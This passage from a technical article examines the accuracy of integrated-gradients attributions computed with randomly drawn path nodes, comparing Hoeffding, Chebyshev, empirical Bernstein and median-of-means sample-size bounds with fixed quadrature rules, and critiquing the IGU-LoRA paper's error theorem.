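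Unbiasedness is more useful when someone averages attributions over many inputs. With new random nodes for each of 1,000 inputs, the sampling errors largely cancel, and the standard error of the average is about 32 times smaller than for a typical single input. Averaging doesn't remove the errors of a fixed rule if they all have the same sign, which may happen. The right-endpoint rule's errors do, for example, whenever the gradient rises along the path.

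The second benefit is a standard error that requires no further gradient evaluations. In practice σ_i is unknown, but the sample provides an estimate of it:

s_i² = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ_k (g_i(α_k) − ḡ_i)²

where ḡ_i is the average of the m gradients. The estimated standard error is |x_i − x_i'| · s_i/√m. For the draw of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, s is 0.80 and the standard error is 0.46, so the result for feature 1 is 0.73 ± 0.46. That is a fair warning about an estimate from three nodes, although this one happened to be close. Przybyłowicz shows that an interval of about two standard errors on each side contains the exact value in about 95% of runs when m is large. (He advises against computing s² as the difference between the sum of squares and m · ḡ², because subtracting two nearly equal numbers loses precision.) For a guarantee at a particular m, the user needs a concentration bound such as Hoeffding's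 inequality.

The standard error can be badly wrong when g has a narrow spike. On the steep logistic function, nearly the whole integral lies between α = 0.05 and 0.15, and about 35% of ten-node runs have no node there. These runs give an average attribution of about 0.015 and a standard error of about 0.02, although the exact attribution is 1.00. A user who keeps adding nodes until the standard error looks small enough is especially likely to stop in such a run.

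Random nodes are easy to add. If ḡ is the average of m gradients, the average after one more is ḡ + (g(α_{m+1}) − ḡ)/(m + 1). Two runs of 50 independently drawn nodes can be combined into one run of 100, and a job stopped halfway by a time limit fixed in advance still gives a valid estimate. Going from 10 to 11 midpoint nodes moves every node, so none of the ten earlier gradients can be reused. The endpoint and trapezoid rules do keep all their nodes when the number of steps doubles, as does the midpoint rule when the number triples. Fixed rules are therefore less flexible, but their faster convergence usually matters more.

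### Features share their errors

All features use the same m nodes, since drawing separate ones for each would multiply the computation by the number of features. With random nodes, this sharing makes the errors of different features correlated. The covariance of two estimates is

(x_i − x_i') · (x_j − x_j') · Cov(g_i(α), g_j(α)) / m

In the running example, g_1 is always twice g_2, so the correlation is 1. A draw with too many nodes near α = 1 overestimates both attributions by the same percentage. For example, the attributions in the three-node example, 0.733 and 0.367, add up to 1.1, so both are 10% too high.

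The completeness gap is therefore random too. Its expected value is zero, and its variance is

Var(gap) = (1/m) · Var(Σ_i (x_i − x_i') · g_i(α))

The sum inside the brackets is the slope of the output along the line. In the running example, that slope is 3α², so the gap has a standard error of 0.28 with ten nodes and 0.089 with 100. Treating the two features' errors as independent would give a standard error of only 0.21 for ten nodes.

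Errors can also cancel. For F(x_1, x_2) = x_1² + 2x_2 − x_2², again with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path gradients are 2α and 2 − 2α, and both exact attributions are 1. The nodes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give 1.067 and 0.933, which are both wrong but still sum to 2. The output rises at a constant rate along the line, so the total is exactly 2 and the gap is zero for any draw.

Some random methods have a fixed total. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes methods for explaining bank forecasts, including permutation SHAP, which switches the features from their old to their new values one at a time in a random order and records how much the output changes at each switch. These changes always add up to the full difference in output, so only the division among the features is random.

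### A new seed gives a new answer

The random nodes depend on the software's seed, so runs with different seeds use different nodes. With 50 random nodes, the attribution of feature 1 has a standard error of 0.084, so two such runs typically differ by about 0.12, or 18% of the exact value.

The effect on rankings depends on how the features' errors are correlated. In the running example, no seed can put feature 2 ahead of feature 1, because feature 1's estimated attribution is always twice feature 2's. In the second example, the exact attributions are equal, so chance decides which feature ranks first, and with 50 nodes the estimates are typically 0.16 apart. To judge whether one feature is ahead of another, a user should compute the standard error from the difference between their gradients at each node, because combining their separate standard errors as if they were independent ignores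 the correlation.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much a feature ranking can change between runs of SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. They kept the trained model and the input fixed and redrew the 100 data rows that SHAP uses to fill in absent features. In their example of a denied loan, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another. The model's prediction had high confidence in both runs. Differences in attribution size sometimes looked small even when the top-ranked features had changed.

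This randomness came from the data rows and possibly from SHAP's sampling of feature subsets, which the experiment could not fully control. The experiment did not draw α at random, so we can't use the results to estimate how large the effect would be for integrated gradients. They do show that a single run can look authoritative even when another seed would have given a different explanation.

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* recommends fixed seeds, standard errors and a check of the completeness gap for Gradient SHAP, which draws both a baseline and a node at random. With a single baseline, Gradient SHAP is the plain Monte Carlo estimate described here. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible but not more accurate. It produces a fixed rule whose nodes were placed at random, and if every input gets the same seed, the errors no longer cancel in an average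 over inputs.

The number of draws matters more than the seed, and defaults differ widely. Captum's version of Gradient SHAP uses five, which would give a standard error of 0.27 on an attribution of 0.67 for feature 1 with a single baseline. The SHAP library's documentation lists a sampling explainer with a default of 200 draws, which would reduce the standard error to 0.042. The explainer also has settings for the seed and for returning variances.

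### Few experiments compare the two directly

Almost no published experiments compare uniformly drawn α with evenly spaced α for plain integrated gradients. Sotoudeh and Thakur had exact attributions for comparison but tested only fixed rules. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, reporting errors orders of magnitude smaller for a fixed sum than for random sampling on a three-variable function. However, it samples baselines along the path and weights the gradients differently from plain integrated gradients.

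*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) tests how many random draws are enough when each draw picks both a baseline and an α. On a synthetic dataset, the attributions had converged by 100 to 200 draws, compared with the values at 1,000. Variation between baselines contributes to the error, so the result doesn't show how many nodes a single baseline needs. The paper also didn't test evenly spaced α.

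*IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws nodes at random to save computation during fine-tuning. The method adds small matrices to a language model's layers and applies integrated gradients to the weights to decide how large each matrix should be. A trapezoid rule with 20 steps would need 21 gradients per score. The method instead draws one of the 19 interior grid points for each mini-batch, a small group of training examples, and averages the scores over 16 mini-batches.

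The paper's error bound has a grid term proportional to 1/(12N²) and a sampling term proportional to 1/√M, where N is the number of steps and M the number of mini-batches. With the paper's settings, these factors are 1/4,800 and 1/4, so sampling error is probably the larger of the two unless the gradient curves very sharply along the path. The bound also doesn't quite match the algorithm, because the proof averages signed gradients and then takes the absolute value, while the algorithm averages absolute values. The results differ when the gradient changes sign between nodes.

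Cui and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, varied by at most 0.02 percentage points across five seeds at each batch size. This suggests that their application tolerates noisy scores, which it smooths over time and uses only to decide what to keep. They didn't measure the error of the scores or compare them with scores from the full trapezoid rule.

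The variance formula gives a rough idea of what a direct test on image networks would find. For a standard error of 5%, a feature needs 400 · (σ_i/mean)² random nodes, where the mean is that of its gradient along the path. That is 400 nodes if σ_i equals the mean and 3,600 if σ_i is three times the mean, which can easily happen when a pixel's gradient changes sign along the path. Sotoudeh and Thakur's trapezoid rule needed 92 to 223 nodes on average for a 5% error over the whole image. The two error measures aren't identical, but random nodes would probably need more gradient evaluations than the trapezoid rule on those networks too.

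## How many random nodes does Hoeffding's inequality require?

Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,952 random nodes to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 on feature 1 of the running example in at least 95% of runs. The midpoint rule achieves the same accuracy with two nodes. Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only an interval that contains every value of the path gradient, while the midpoint rule's error bound uses a limit on the gradient's second derivative along the path.

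### The inequality

A concentration bound is an upper limit on the probability that a sample average differs from its mean by more than a given amount. It holds for any m, whereas a standard error gives a reliable interval only when m is large. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the best-known concentration bounds, comes from Hoeffding (1994), *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a 1963 paper.

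Suppose g(α) lies in an interval of width R for every α in [0, 1]. R is the range. Let μ be the exact integral of g, and let ḡ be the average of g at m independent, uniformly drawn nodes. Then for any ε > 0,

P(|ḡ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²/R²)

The bound requires nothing else of g, so it holds even when g jumps, as it can for ReLU networks. The more general version in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives each random value its own interval and sums the squared widths.

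The one-feature function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, is a good test of the inequality. Its gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each random node is like a fair coin flip, and R is 1. With 100 nodes, the inequality guarantees that the probability of missing the true average of 1/2 by 0.25 or more is at most 2 · exp(−12.5), about seven in a million. The exact probability is the chance of getting at least 75 heads or at least 75 tails in 100 flips, which is about 0.6 in a million.

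### Why it holds

Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar (2019), in *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities*, give a full proof, which has three steps.

It starts from Markov's inequality: if X is never negative, then P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a. The error ḡ − μ can be negative, so the proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error instead. For any s > 0,

P(ḡ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−smε) · (E[e^(s(g(α) − μ))])^m

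The power m appears because the nodes are independent, which makes the mean of a product equal to the product of the means.

The next step is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the expectation in the brackets:

E[e^(s(g(α) − μ))] ≤ e^(s²R²/8)

An exponential is convex, so within the interval it lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Among all gradients with the same interval and mean, the expectation is therefore largest for one that takes only the two extreme values. For that gradient, the logarithm of the expectation and its slope are both zero at s = 0. Its second derivative is R² · p(1 − p) for some p between 0 and 1, which is at most R²/4. Taylor's theorem then gives an upper bound of s²R²/8 on the logarithm.

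Putting the two steps together gives the bound exp(−smε + ms²R²/8) for every positive s. The smallest value occurs at s = 4ε/R² and equals exp(−2mε²/R²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, and adding the two probabilities gives the factor 2. (Abhishek and colleagues first state the inequality for a sum with an extra n² in the exponent. That factor belongs to the version for averages, and the formula they go on to prove doesn't have it.)

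### From the inequality to a number of nodes

To keep the probability of a large error below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for m:

m ≥ R² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many nodes, the averaged gradient is within ε of the exact average with probability at least 1 − δ. The attribution is then within |x_i − x_i'| · ε of its exact value. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives a sample size for Shapley values in the same way, where R is the range of the change in a group's value when one player joins.

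For feature 1, the gradient g(α) = 2α² lies in [0, 2], so R = 2. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4 · 3.689/0.005, which rounds up to 2,952 nodes. If the user knows only that |g| is at most 2, and not that g is never negative, the interval is [−2, 2]. R then doubles to 4, and the requirement rises to 11,805 nodes, about four times as many.

The textbook constant can increase the number of nodes required by another factor of four. Przybyłowicz writes the inequality with 8 · (max |g|)² in the denominator of the exponent, which gives 47,218 nodes for |g| ≤ 2. But 11,805 nodes are enough, because μ is a fixed number and g − μ therefore stays in an interval of width 4. The larger constant would be right if g − μ could fall anywhere between −4 and 4.

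The tolerance of 0.05 is absolute. It is 7.5% of the exact attribution of 0.667, so these counts are lower than a relative error of 5% would require. The number of nodes depends on R and ε only through the ratio R/ε, which is 40 here. For a pixel whose gradient has a range ten times its mean, a relative error of 5% gives a ratio of 200 and requires 73,778 nodes.

The formula also works in reverse. With m nodes, the guaranteed error is

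ε = R · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

With 50 random nodes, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.38 for feature 1 with 95% probability, which is more than half the attribution. Achara and colleagues used at most 2,048 points for any one integral. With that many random nodes, the guaranteed error for feature 1 would be at most 0.06, but this feature belongs to a two-term polynomial, which is much simpler than a language model.

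All this assumes that the user knows R before sampling. The user can't get R from the largest and smallest gradients in the sample, because the sample may have missed a spike.

### Why other methods give different numbers

The table shows how many nodes several methods require for feature 1 with ε = 0.05. For the random methods, δ is also 0.05.

| Method | What the user knows | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
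| Hoeffding | g is in [0, 2] | 2,952 |
| Hoeffding | \|g\| ≤ 2 | 11,805 |
| Chebyshev | the variance, 0.356 | 2,845 |
| Chebyshev | \|g\| ≤ 2 | 32,000 |
| Normal approximation | the variance, 0.356 | 547 |
| Right endpoint | g itself | 21 |
| Midpoint | g itself, or \|g''\| ≤ 4 | 2 |

Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance σ² of the path gradient instead of its range. It follows from applying Markov's inequality to the squared error, and it gives

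P(|ḡ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(mε²), so m ≥ σ²/(δε²)

*Sensitivity Analysis on Policy-Augmented Graphical Hybrid Models with Shapley Value Estimation* (2024) derives this sample size next to Hoeffding's for another sampled attribution. On feature 1 the two come out almost equal, at 2,845 and 2,952, but this is a coincidence of choosing δ = 0.05. Chebyshev's requirement grows as 1/δ, while Hoeffding's grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ:

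| δ | Chebyshev, known variance | Hoeffding, g in [0, 2] | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,845 | 2,952 | 547 |
| 0.01 | 14,223 | 4,239 | 944 |
| 0.001 | 142,223 | 6,081 | 1,540 |

The comparison at δ = 0.05 also favors Chebyshev because it uses the exact variance, and someone who knows the exact variance probably knows the integral too. If the user knows only that |g| ≤ 2, the variance could be as large as 4, which happens when the gradient is 2 on half the line and −2 on the other half. Chebyshev then requires 32,000 nodes. For a gradient in [0, 2], the variance is at most 1, so Chebyshev requires 8,000. In both cases, Chebyshev requires about 2.7 times as many nodes as Hoeffding does with the same information.

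The normal approximation treats the error as normally distributed with standard deviation σ/√m. For 95% confidence it requires m ≥ (1.96 · σ/ε)², which is 547 nodes. Hoeffding's figure is 5.4 times larger. A factor of 2.8 arises because the inequality has to allow for a variance of 1, which is 2.8 times the true variance. The remaining factor of 1.9 arises because the exponential bound is looser than the actual tail of the normal distribution. Hoeffding's guarantee is therefore very cautious, since with 2,952 nodes the error on feature 1 exceeds 0.05 in about five runs in a million, compared with the permitted five in a hundred.

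For a gradient this well-behaved, 547 nodes would be enough. But the normal approximation is not guaranteed to hold at any particular m, and it fails when the sample misses a narrow spike in the gradient, as with the steep logistic function.

A sharper inequality could remove only part of the difference. Among gradients in [0, 2], random sampling does worst on one that is 0 on half the line and 2 on the other half, which needs about 1,537 nodes by the normal approximation. A bound based on the range alone must cover this case, so it can't require many fewer nodes and could reduce Hoeffding's 2,952 by at most about half. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved the 1963 bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

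The fixed rules need so few nodes because the integrand for feature 1 is smooth. The right-endpoint rule's error is exactly 1/m + 1/(3m²), which is 0.051 with 20 nodes and 0.048 with 21. The midpoint rule's error is 1/(6m²), or 0.042 with two nodes.

If the user knows only the range, however, no fixed rule can guarantee a useful error bound. For any set of fixed nodes, there is a gradient that is 0 at all of them and 2 almost everywhere else, so the rule returns 0 when the exact average is 2. Random nodes avoid this problem because the gradient is determined before they are drawn and so can't be arranged around them. This is the advantage of Hoeffding's inequality over a quadrature bound, but it requires thousands of nodes.

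A little extra knowledge also removes the advantage. If the user knows that the gradient stays in [0, 2] and never decreases along the line, the midpoint rule's error is at most R/(2m), even if the gradient jumps. Twenty nodes then keep the error to at most 0.05 with certainty.

### All features at once

A 95% guarantee for each feature separately is weaker than a 95% guarantee for the whole explanation. If each of the 150,528 features of a 224-by-224 colour photograph had a 5% chance of an error above the tolerance, about 7,500 features would have errors that large on average.

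The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Allowing each of n features a failure probability of δ/n therefore keeps the overall probability below δ, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ R² · ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

The same m nodes can still be used for every feature, because the union bound doesn't require the features' errors to be independent. For 150,528 features, the logarithm rises from 3.69 to 15.61. If all features have the same range and tolerance as feature 1, the required number of nodes grows 4.2-fold, from 2,952 to 12,489. A single 95% guarantee covering every pixel value in 1,000 such photographs would require 18,015 nodes per photograph.

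Chebyshev's inequality is hopeless here. Dividing δ by n multiplies its requirement by n, which brings the 2,845 nodes to about 428 million.

The assumption of equal ranges and tolerances matters more than the number of features. When ranges or tolerances differ across features, the feature with the largest ratio of range to tolerance determines how many nodes are needed for all of them. For the pixel with a ratio of 200, a guarantee across the whole photograph requires 312,216 nodes, which is more than most people would use for one explanation.

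The union bound can also require more nodes than necessary. In the running example, feature 1's error is always twice feature 2's, so whenever feature 1's error is within 0.05, feature 2's is too. The 2,952 nodes therefore cover both features, but the union bound with n = 2 and equal ranges gives 3,506. Neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so an image probably also needs fewer nodes than the formula gives.

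Accurate individual attributions don't guarantee an accurate total, because thousands of small errors of the same sign can add up. A user who cares about the total can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the slope of the output along the line. In the running example that slope is 3α², which has a range of 3, so the inequality requires 6,640 nodes to get the total within 0.05.

### The IGU-LoRA theorem

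Cui and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the mixture of fixed and random nodes in IGU-LoRA, their method for scoring a language model's weights during fine-tuning. For a weight w in the fine-tuning adjustment, g(α) is the derivative of the training loss with respect to w when the whole adjustment is scaled by α. The baseline is no adjustment (α = 0), and the exact score is |w| times the absolute value of the integral of g.

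The trapezoid rule with N steps approximates that integral by

(1/N) · [g(0)/2 + g(1/N) + … + g((N−1)/N) + g(1)/2]

Cui and colleagues keep the two endpoint terms and estimate the sum of the N − 1 interior terms by sampling. They draw M interior grid points at random with replacement, average g over them, and multiply the average by N − 1.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The path gradient is twice continuously differentiable with |g''| ≤ C_2, its absolute value is at most B at the interior grid points, and the M draws are independent and uniform. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the score is at most

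|w| · [C_2/(12N²) + B · √(2 · ln(2/δ)/M)]

The first term is the ordinary trapezoid error. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality for values in [−B, B], where R = 2B. The published statement replaces the numbers in the second term with an unspecified constant c and uses ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ). For δ up to 1/2, c = 2 is enough. The bound for *GRALIS* has a similar two-part form.

Cui and colleagues use the smoothness assumption to show that B = |g(0)| + |g'(0)| + C_2 is always large enough, but this value can be larger than necessary. For feature 1 of the running example it is 4, although the gradient never exceeds 2, and doubling B quadruples the number of draws required. Cui and colleagues give no values of B or C_2 for a trained model, so the theorem shows how the error shrinks with N and M but not how large it is.

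The smoothness assumption is also hard to reconcile with one of their reasons for using integrated gradients, which is that ReLU units can stop passing on any gradient. In a network with ReLU units, g has jumps, so the 1/N² term fails. The assumption is more reasonable for the language models in their experiments, which use smooth activation functions.

#### Is the sampling worth it?

With their settings of N = 20 and M = 16, and with δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.68 · B. The guarantee is of little use because it allows an error of 68% of the largest possible gradient. Reducing the sampling term to 5% of B would take 2,952 draws, the same number as for feature 1, because the ratio of range to tolerance is again 40.

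For feature 1, the full trapezoid rule with 20 steps has an error of 0.0008. Sampling 16 of its interior points adds a standard error of 0.13, about 160 times as much. The bound on the sampling error is 1.23, nearly twice the feature's attribution of 0.667.

The full grid has only 19 interior points, so 16 draws save just three gradient evaluations. Once M reaches N − 1, sampling takes as many evaluations as the whole grid, and evaluating the whole grid removes the sampling term. When g is smooth, the sampled rule is also less accurate at small M. With four interior evaluations, a complete five-step trapezoid rule has an error of 0.013 on feature 1, while four random draws from the 20-step grid give a standard error of 0.27.

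Kamalov and colleagues also replace random sampling with a fixed sum, in a related method that averages over random baselines on the line. They show that this average equals a single weighted integral over α. For smooth models, a fixed sum approximates that integral with an error of order 1/m, compared with 1/√m for sampling.

IGU-LoRA uses a new mini-batch for each draw, so the average also covers more of the data, which is one reason to spread the nodes across mini-batches. Running the full grid on a single mini-batch would give a precise integral of an unrepresentative loss. Shuffling the 19 interior points and using each once before repeating any keeps the wider data coverage and reduces the sampling error. Hoeffding proved that the inequality also holds for draws without replacement. On feature 1, 16 different points give a standard error of 0.055, compared with 0.13 for 16 draws with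 replacement, and all 19 points give zero.

The theorem assumes that g is one fixed function, although the examples and the weights both change between mini-batches. Its sampling term therefore covers only the randomness in α, and the real scores have further noise from the data.

It is also unclear how many draws the method uses. The theorem defines M as the number of mini-batches in a training epoch, but elsewhere Cui and colleagues call it the mini-batch size. The list of settings gives M = 16. BoolQ has 9,427 training examples, so with the stated batch size of 16, an epoch would have about 590 mini-batches. If M is 590, the sampling term falls to 0.11 · B, but with that many draws the method could have gone through the whole interior grid 31 times.

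#### What the experiments can tell us

The scoring formula in the paper differs from the estimator in the proof. For each mini-batch it uses

(|w|/(2N)) · |g(0) + 2 · g(α_k) + g(1)|

where α_k is the sampled point. The factor N − 1 is missing. On feature 1 with N = 20, this formula averages 0.0825, when the trapezoid rule gives 0.6675. A shrinkage common to all weights would hardly matter, because the method only compares scores. But without the factor, the two ends of the path make up half of the total weight, instead of one twentieth. If the software follows the printed formula, the scores depend much more on the gradients at the ends than an integrated gradient should, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

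Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with different values of N. Accuracy on BoolQ was 82.02% with N = 4, 82.14% with N = 10 and 82.45% with N = 20. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 33.83%, 33.95% and 34.16% for the same values of N. Without the path integral, accuracy was 81.87% on BoolQ and 33.76% on GSM8K.

These differences are small. On BoolQ's 3,270 test questions, going from N = 4 to N = 20 gained 14 correct answers, and the whole path integral gained 19. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a larger N to help much, since its sampling term doesn't depend on N and is probably the larger of its two terms. Final accuracy is a crude measure of integration error, because many different sets of scores could lead to similar layer sizes.

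The evidence that the random draws do no harm is weaker than it looks. Cui and colleagues report accuracies such as 82.45%, 82.46% and 82.47% for different seeds. Each of the 3,270 test questions accounts for about 0.03 percentage points, so a single pass over the test set cannot produce 82.46% or 82.47%. The figures may be averages over several evaluations, in which case they understate how much individual runs vary.

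## What if the range of the gradient is unknown or very large?

Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee without a valid range R, and when R is very large it requires too many nodes to evaluate in practice. Even a one-feature function whose output stays between 0 and 1 can require 46 million nodes. A user can compute a valid R from a network's weights, but this R is tight only for small networks or short stretches of the line. Bounds that use the variance can need far fewer nodes, though they also depend on a quantity the user may not know.

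### A bounded output with a steep gradient

Take F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5))), with baseline 0 and input 1. The output rises from almost 0 to almost 1, so the exact attribution is 1 to many decimal places. The path gradient is

g(α) = 1000 · F(α) · (1 − F(α))

The gradient of the sigmoid σ(1000(α − 0.5)) peaks at 250 when α = 0.5, and about 99.5% of its integral comes from a region 0.012 wide around that point. Replacing 1000 with a larger number k raises the peak to k/4 while the output stays between 0 and 1, so the output's range can't be used to bound the gradient.

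Fifty random nodes all miss the region with probability 0.988^50, or about 0.55. In a typical run where this happens, the estimated attribution is about 0.0001 and the largest sampled gradient is about 0.003. If the user took 0.003 as R, Hoeffding's formula would give a "guaranteed" error of at most 0.0005. The correct R is 250. For ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula then requires about 46 million nodes, and the normal approximation, with the true variance of 166, requires about 255,000.

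Fixed rules also fail here. With 50 right-endpoint nodes, the attribution is 5, because one node lands on the peak and has a weight of 1/50. With 50 midpoint nodes, which fall on either side of the peak, it is 0.002, but with 51 midpoint nodes it is 4.9. Captum's default, 50 Gauss–Legendre nodes, gives about 0.00001.

The completeness gap reveals all these failures, because the output changes by 1 but the attributions don't sum to 1. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the quadrature error of the integral summed over all features. With one feature, the gap is the attribution's error. Evaluating the output along the line, as Walker and colleagues do to place their nodes, would also reveal the jump.

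Fixed rules quickly become accurate once the nodes are closer together than the width of the peak. From about 315 nodes on, the midpoint and right-endpoint rules both have an error of at most 0.05. The endpoint rule's error bound, M_1/(2m), guarantees this accuracy only from about 962,000 nodes, because M_1 is about 96,000 here. That is about 3,000 times as many nodes as the rule needs.

With two features, a bounded output doesn't limit the attributions. Let F(x_1, x_2) = 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x_1 − x_2))), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal everywhere on the straight line between these points, so the output there is always 0.5. But the partial derivatives along the line are 250 and −250, and so are the exact attributions.

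### Where a valid range can come from

One source of R is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Every partial derivative then lies between -L and L, so R = 2L is valid. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, explain that computing the smallest such L for a neural network is NP-hard, so researchers compute upper bounds instead. The gradient at any single point gives only a lower bound on L, so sampling more gradients can't guarantee a valid R.

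The simplest upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. This is usually far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches a vector passing through the network by its largest factor.

Interval bounds use more information about the line:

1. Let α range over [0, 1] and compute, layer by layer, an interval that contains every value each unit's input can take.
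2. Find the possible slopes of each ReLU. The slope is 1 if the interval is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and anywhere from 0 to 1 otherwise.
3. Apply the chain rule backwards with these intervals. The result is an interval for each feature's gradient, and its width is a valid R.

For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the ReLU's input runs from 1 to −1. Its slope therefore lies in [0, 1], and so does the gradient of f. This gives R = 1, which is the gradient's true range.

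In a deep network the intervals widen at each layer, because the calculation ignores how the units' values depend on one another. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces flat limits with sloping lines, which preserve part of that dependence. If time allows, the method also takes a ReLU that could be on or off and bounds the two cases separately. On a tiny network with 16 inputs and 32 units per hidden layer, its bound was 12.28 and the exact value was 12.13. The table gives its average bounds for larger networks. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and TinyImageNet of small photographs.

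| Network | Product of layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,096 |

The improvement is large, but the bounds are still too large to be useful in Hoeffding's inequality. If 1.05 million were the only known limit on a pixel's gradient, estimating its average to within 1 would take about 8 trillion random nodes. The figures also cover only a small neighbourhood of each image, and a bound for the whole line from a black baseline would probably be looser. However, the figures limit the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels, and the method also computes limits for each feature, which should be smaller.

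Shi and colleagues used the separate limits on a small network that predicts income from census data. They let one feature vary over its full range and held the others fixed. Integrated gradients would follow the same line if the baseline and input differed only in that feature and were at opposite ends of its range. For weekly working hours, they proved that the gradient stays positive for 98 of 100 people. Knowing the sign reduces R from 2L to L.

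Shrinking the region tightens the bound more than anything else. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a 30-layer network with five inputs, for which the product bound was 3.07 × 10^10. The gradient at the centre of their test region had length 0.0015. Their bound came close to that value only when the region was very small. With their most accurate variant, the bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. A user could cut the line into short pieces, bound the gradient on each piece, and take an interval that contains all the results. That requires a separate calculation for every piece, and Xu and Sivaranjani's method so far covers only plain feedforward networks.

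The problem is much worse for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds therefore restrict the inputs to a bounded region. The line from baseline to input lies in such a region, but a finite bound can still be extremely large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained modified transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting the size of the weights. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, but matching the ordinary model's 39.4% raised the bound to 10^264.

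That model operates far from its worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal activation was 160. The range of its gradient is probably modest too, but Hoeffding's formula requires a definite bound on that range.

### Bounds that use the variance

When the gradient is large on only a small part of the line, its variance is much smaller than its range would allow. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that takes advantage of this and estimates the variance from the sample. For independent, uniformly drawn nodes and a gradient with range R, the two-sided version holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

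|ḡ − μ| ≤ s · √(2 · ln(4/δ)/m) + 7R · ln(4/δ)/(3(m − 1))

As before, s is the standard deviation of the sampled gradients. The range appears only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/m. On the steep sigmoid, the bound requires about 679,000 nodes if s is close to the true standard deviation, while Hoeffding's bound requires 46 million. On feature 1 of the running example, whose gradient is spread more evenly, the number of nodes falls by only about a third, from 2,952 to 1,980.

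The empirical Bernstein bound is also much less sensitive to a loose R. If the best available range for the sigmoid were 2,500 instead of 250, the number of samples required by Hoeffding's bound would rise a hundredfold to 4.6 billion, while the number required by the empirical Bernstein bound would only double to 1.4 million.

But the user still needs a valid R, because only the second term accounts for a missed peak. If all 50 nodes miss the peak, s is almost zero, and so is the first term. The second term is still 52, so the bound correctly allows for an attribution of 1.

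Estimating the variance doesn't make the bound much weaker, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes. Bennett's inequality, which is similar but uses the exact variance, would require about 501,000 nodes on the sigmoid.

#### Median-of-means

Median-of-means removes R altogether. The user divides the m nodes into k equal groups, averages the gradient in each group, and takes the median of the k averages. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, show that with k = 8 · ln(1/δ), rounded up, the error is at most

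σ · √(32 · ln(1/δ)/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average is within 2σ/√(m/k) of the exact value with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half the groups are, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that to e^(−k/8). This use of Hoeffding's inequality needs no range for the gradient, because it only counts how many groups fail.

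The user can compute the estimate without knowing σ, but needs an upper bound on σ to know how accurate the estimate is. The sample variance can't provide that bound, for the same reason that the sample maximum can't provide R. Deriving a bound on σ mathematically may be as hard as deriving one on R.

Median-of-means can also do badly with few nodes. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) explains that the plain average performs poorly when rare, very large values distort it. The median reduces the influence of these values, but in the steep sigmoid they make up the whole attribution. With the 24 groups that δ = 0.05 requires, each group needs about 58 nodes before it is more likely than not to contain one near the peak. Below roughly 1,400 nodes in total, the median is therefore usually close to zero. Taking a separate median for each feature also stops the attributions from adding up to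 F(x) − F(x'), even on average.

#### What each method requires

The table shows how many random nodes each method needs on the steep sigmoid for an error of at most 0.05. The empirical Bernstein figures apply if the sample variance is close to 166.

| Method | What the user must know | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | R | 46.1 million | 95.0 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | R | 679,000 | 1.29 million |
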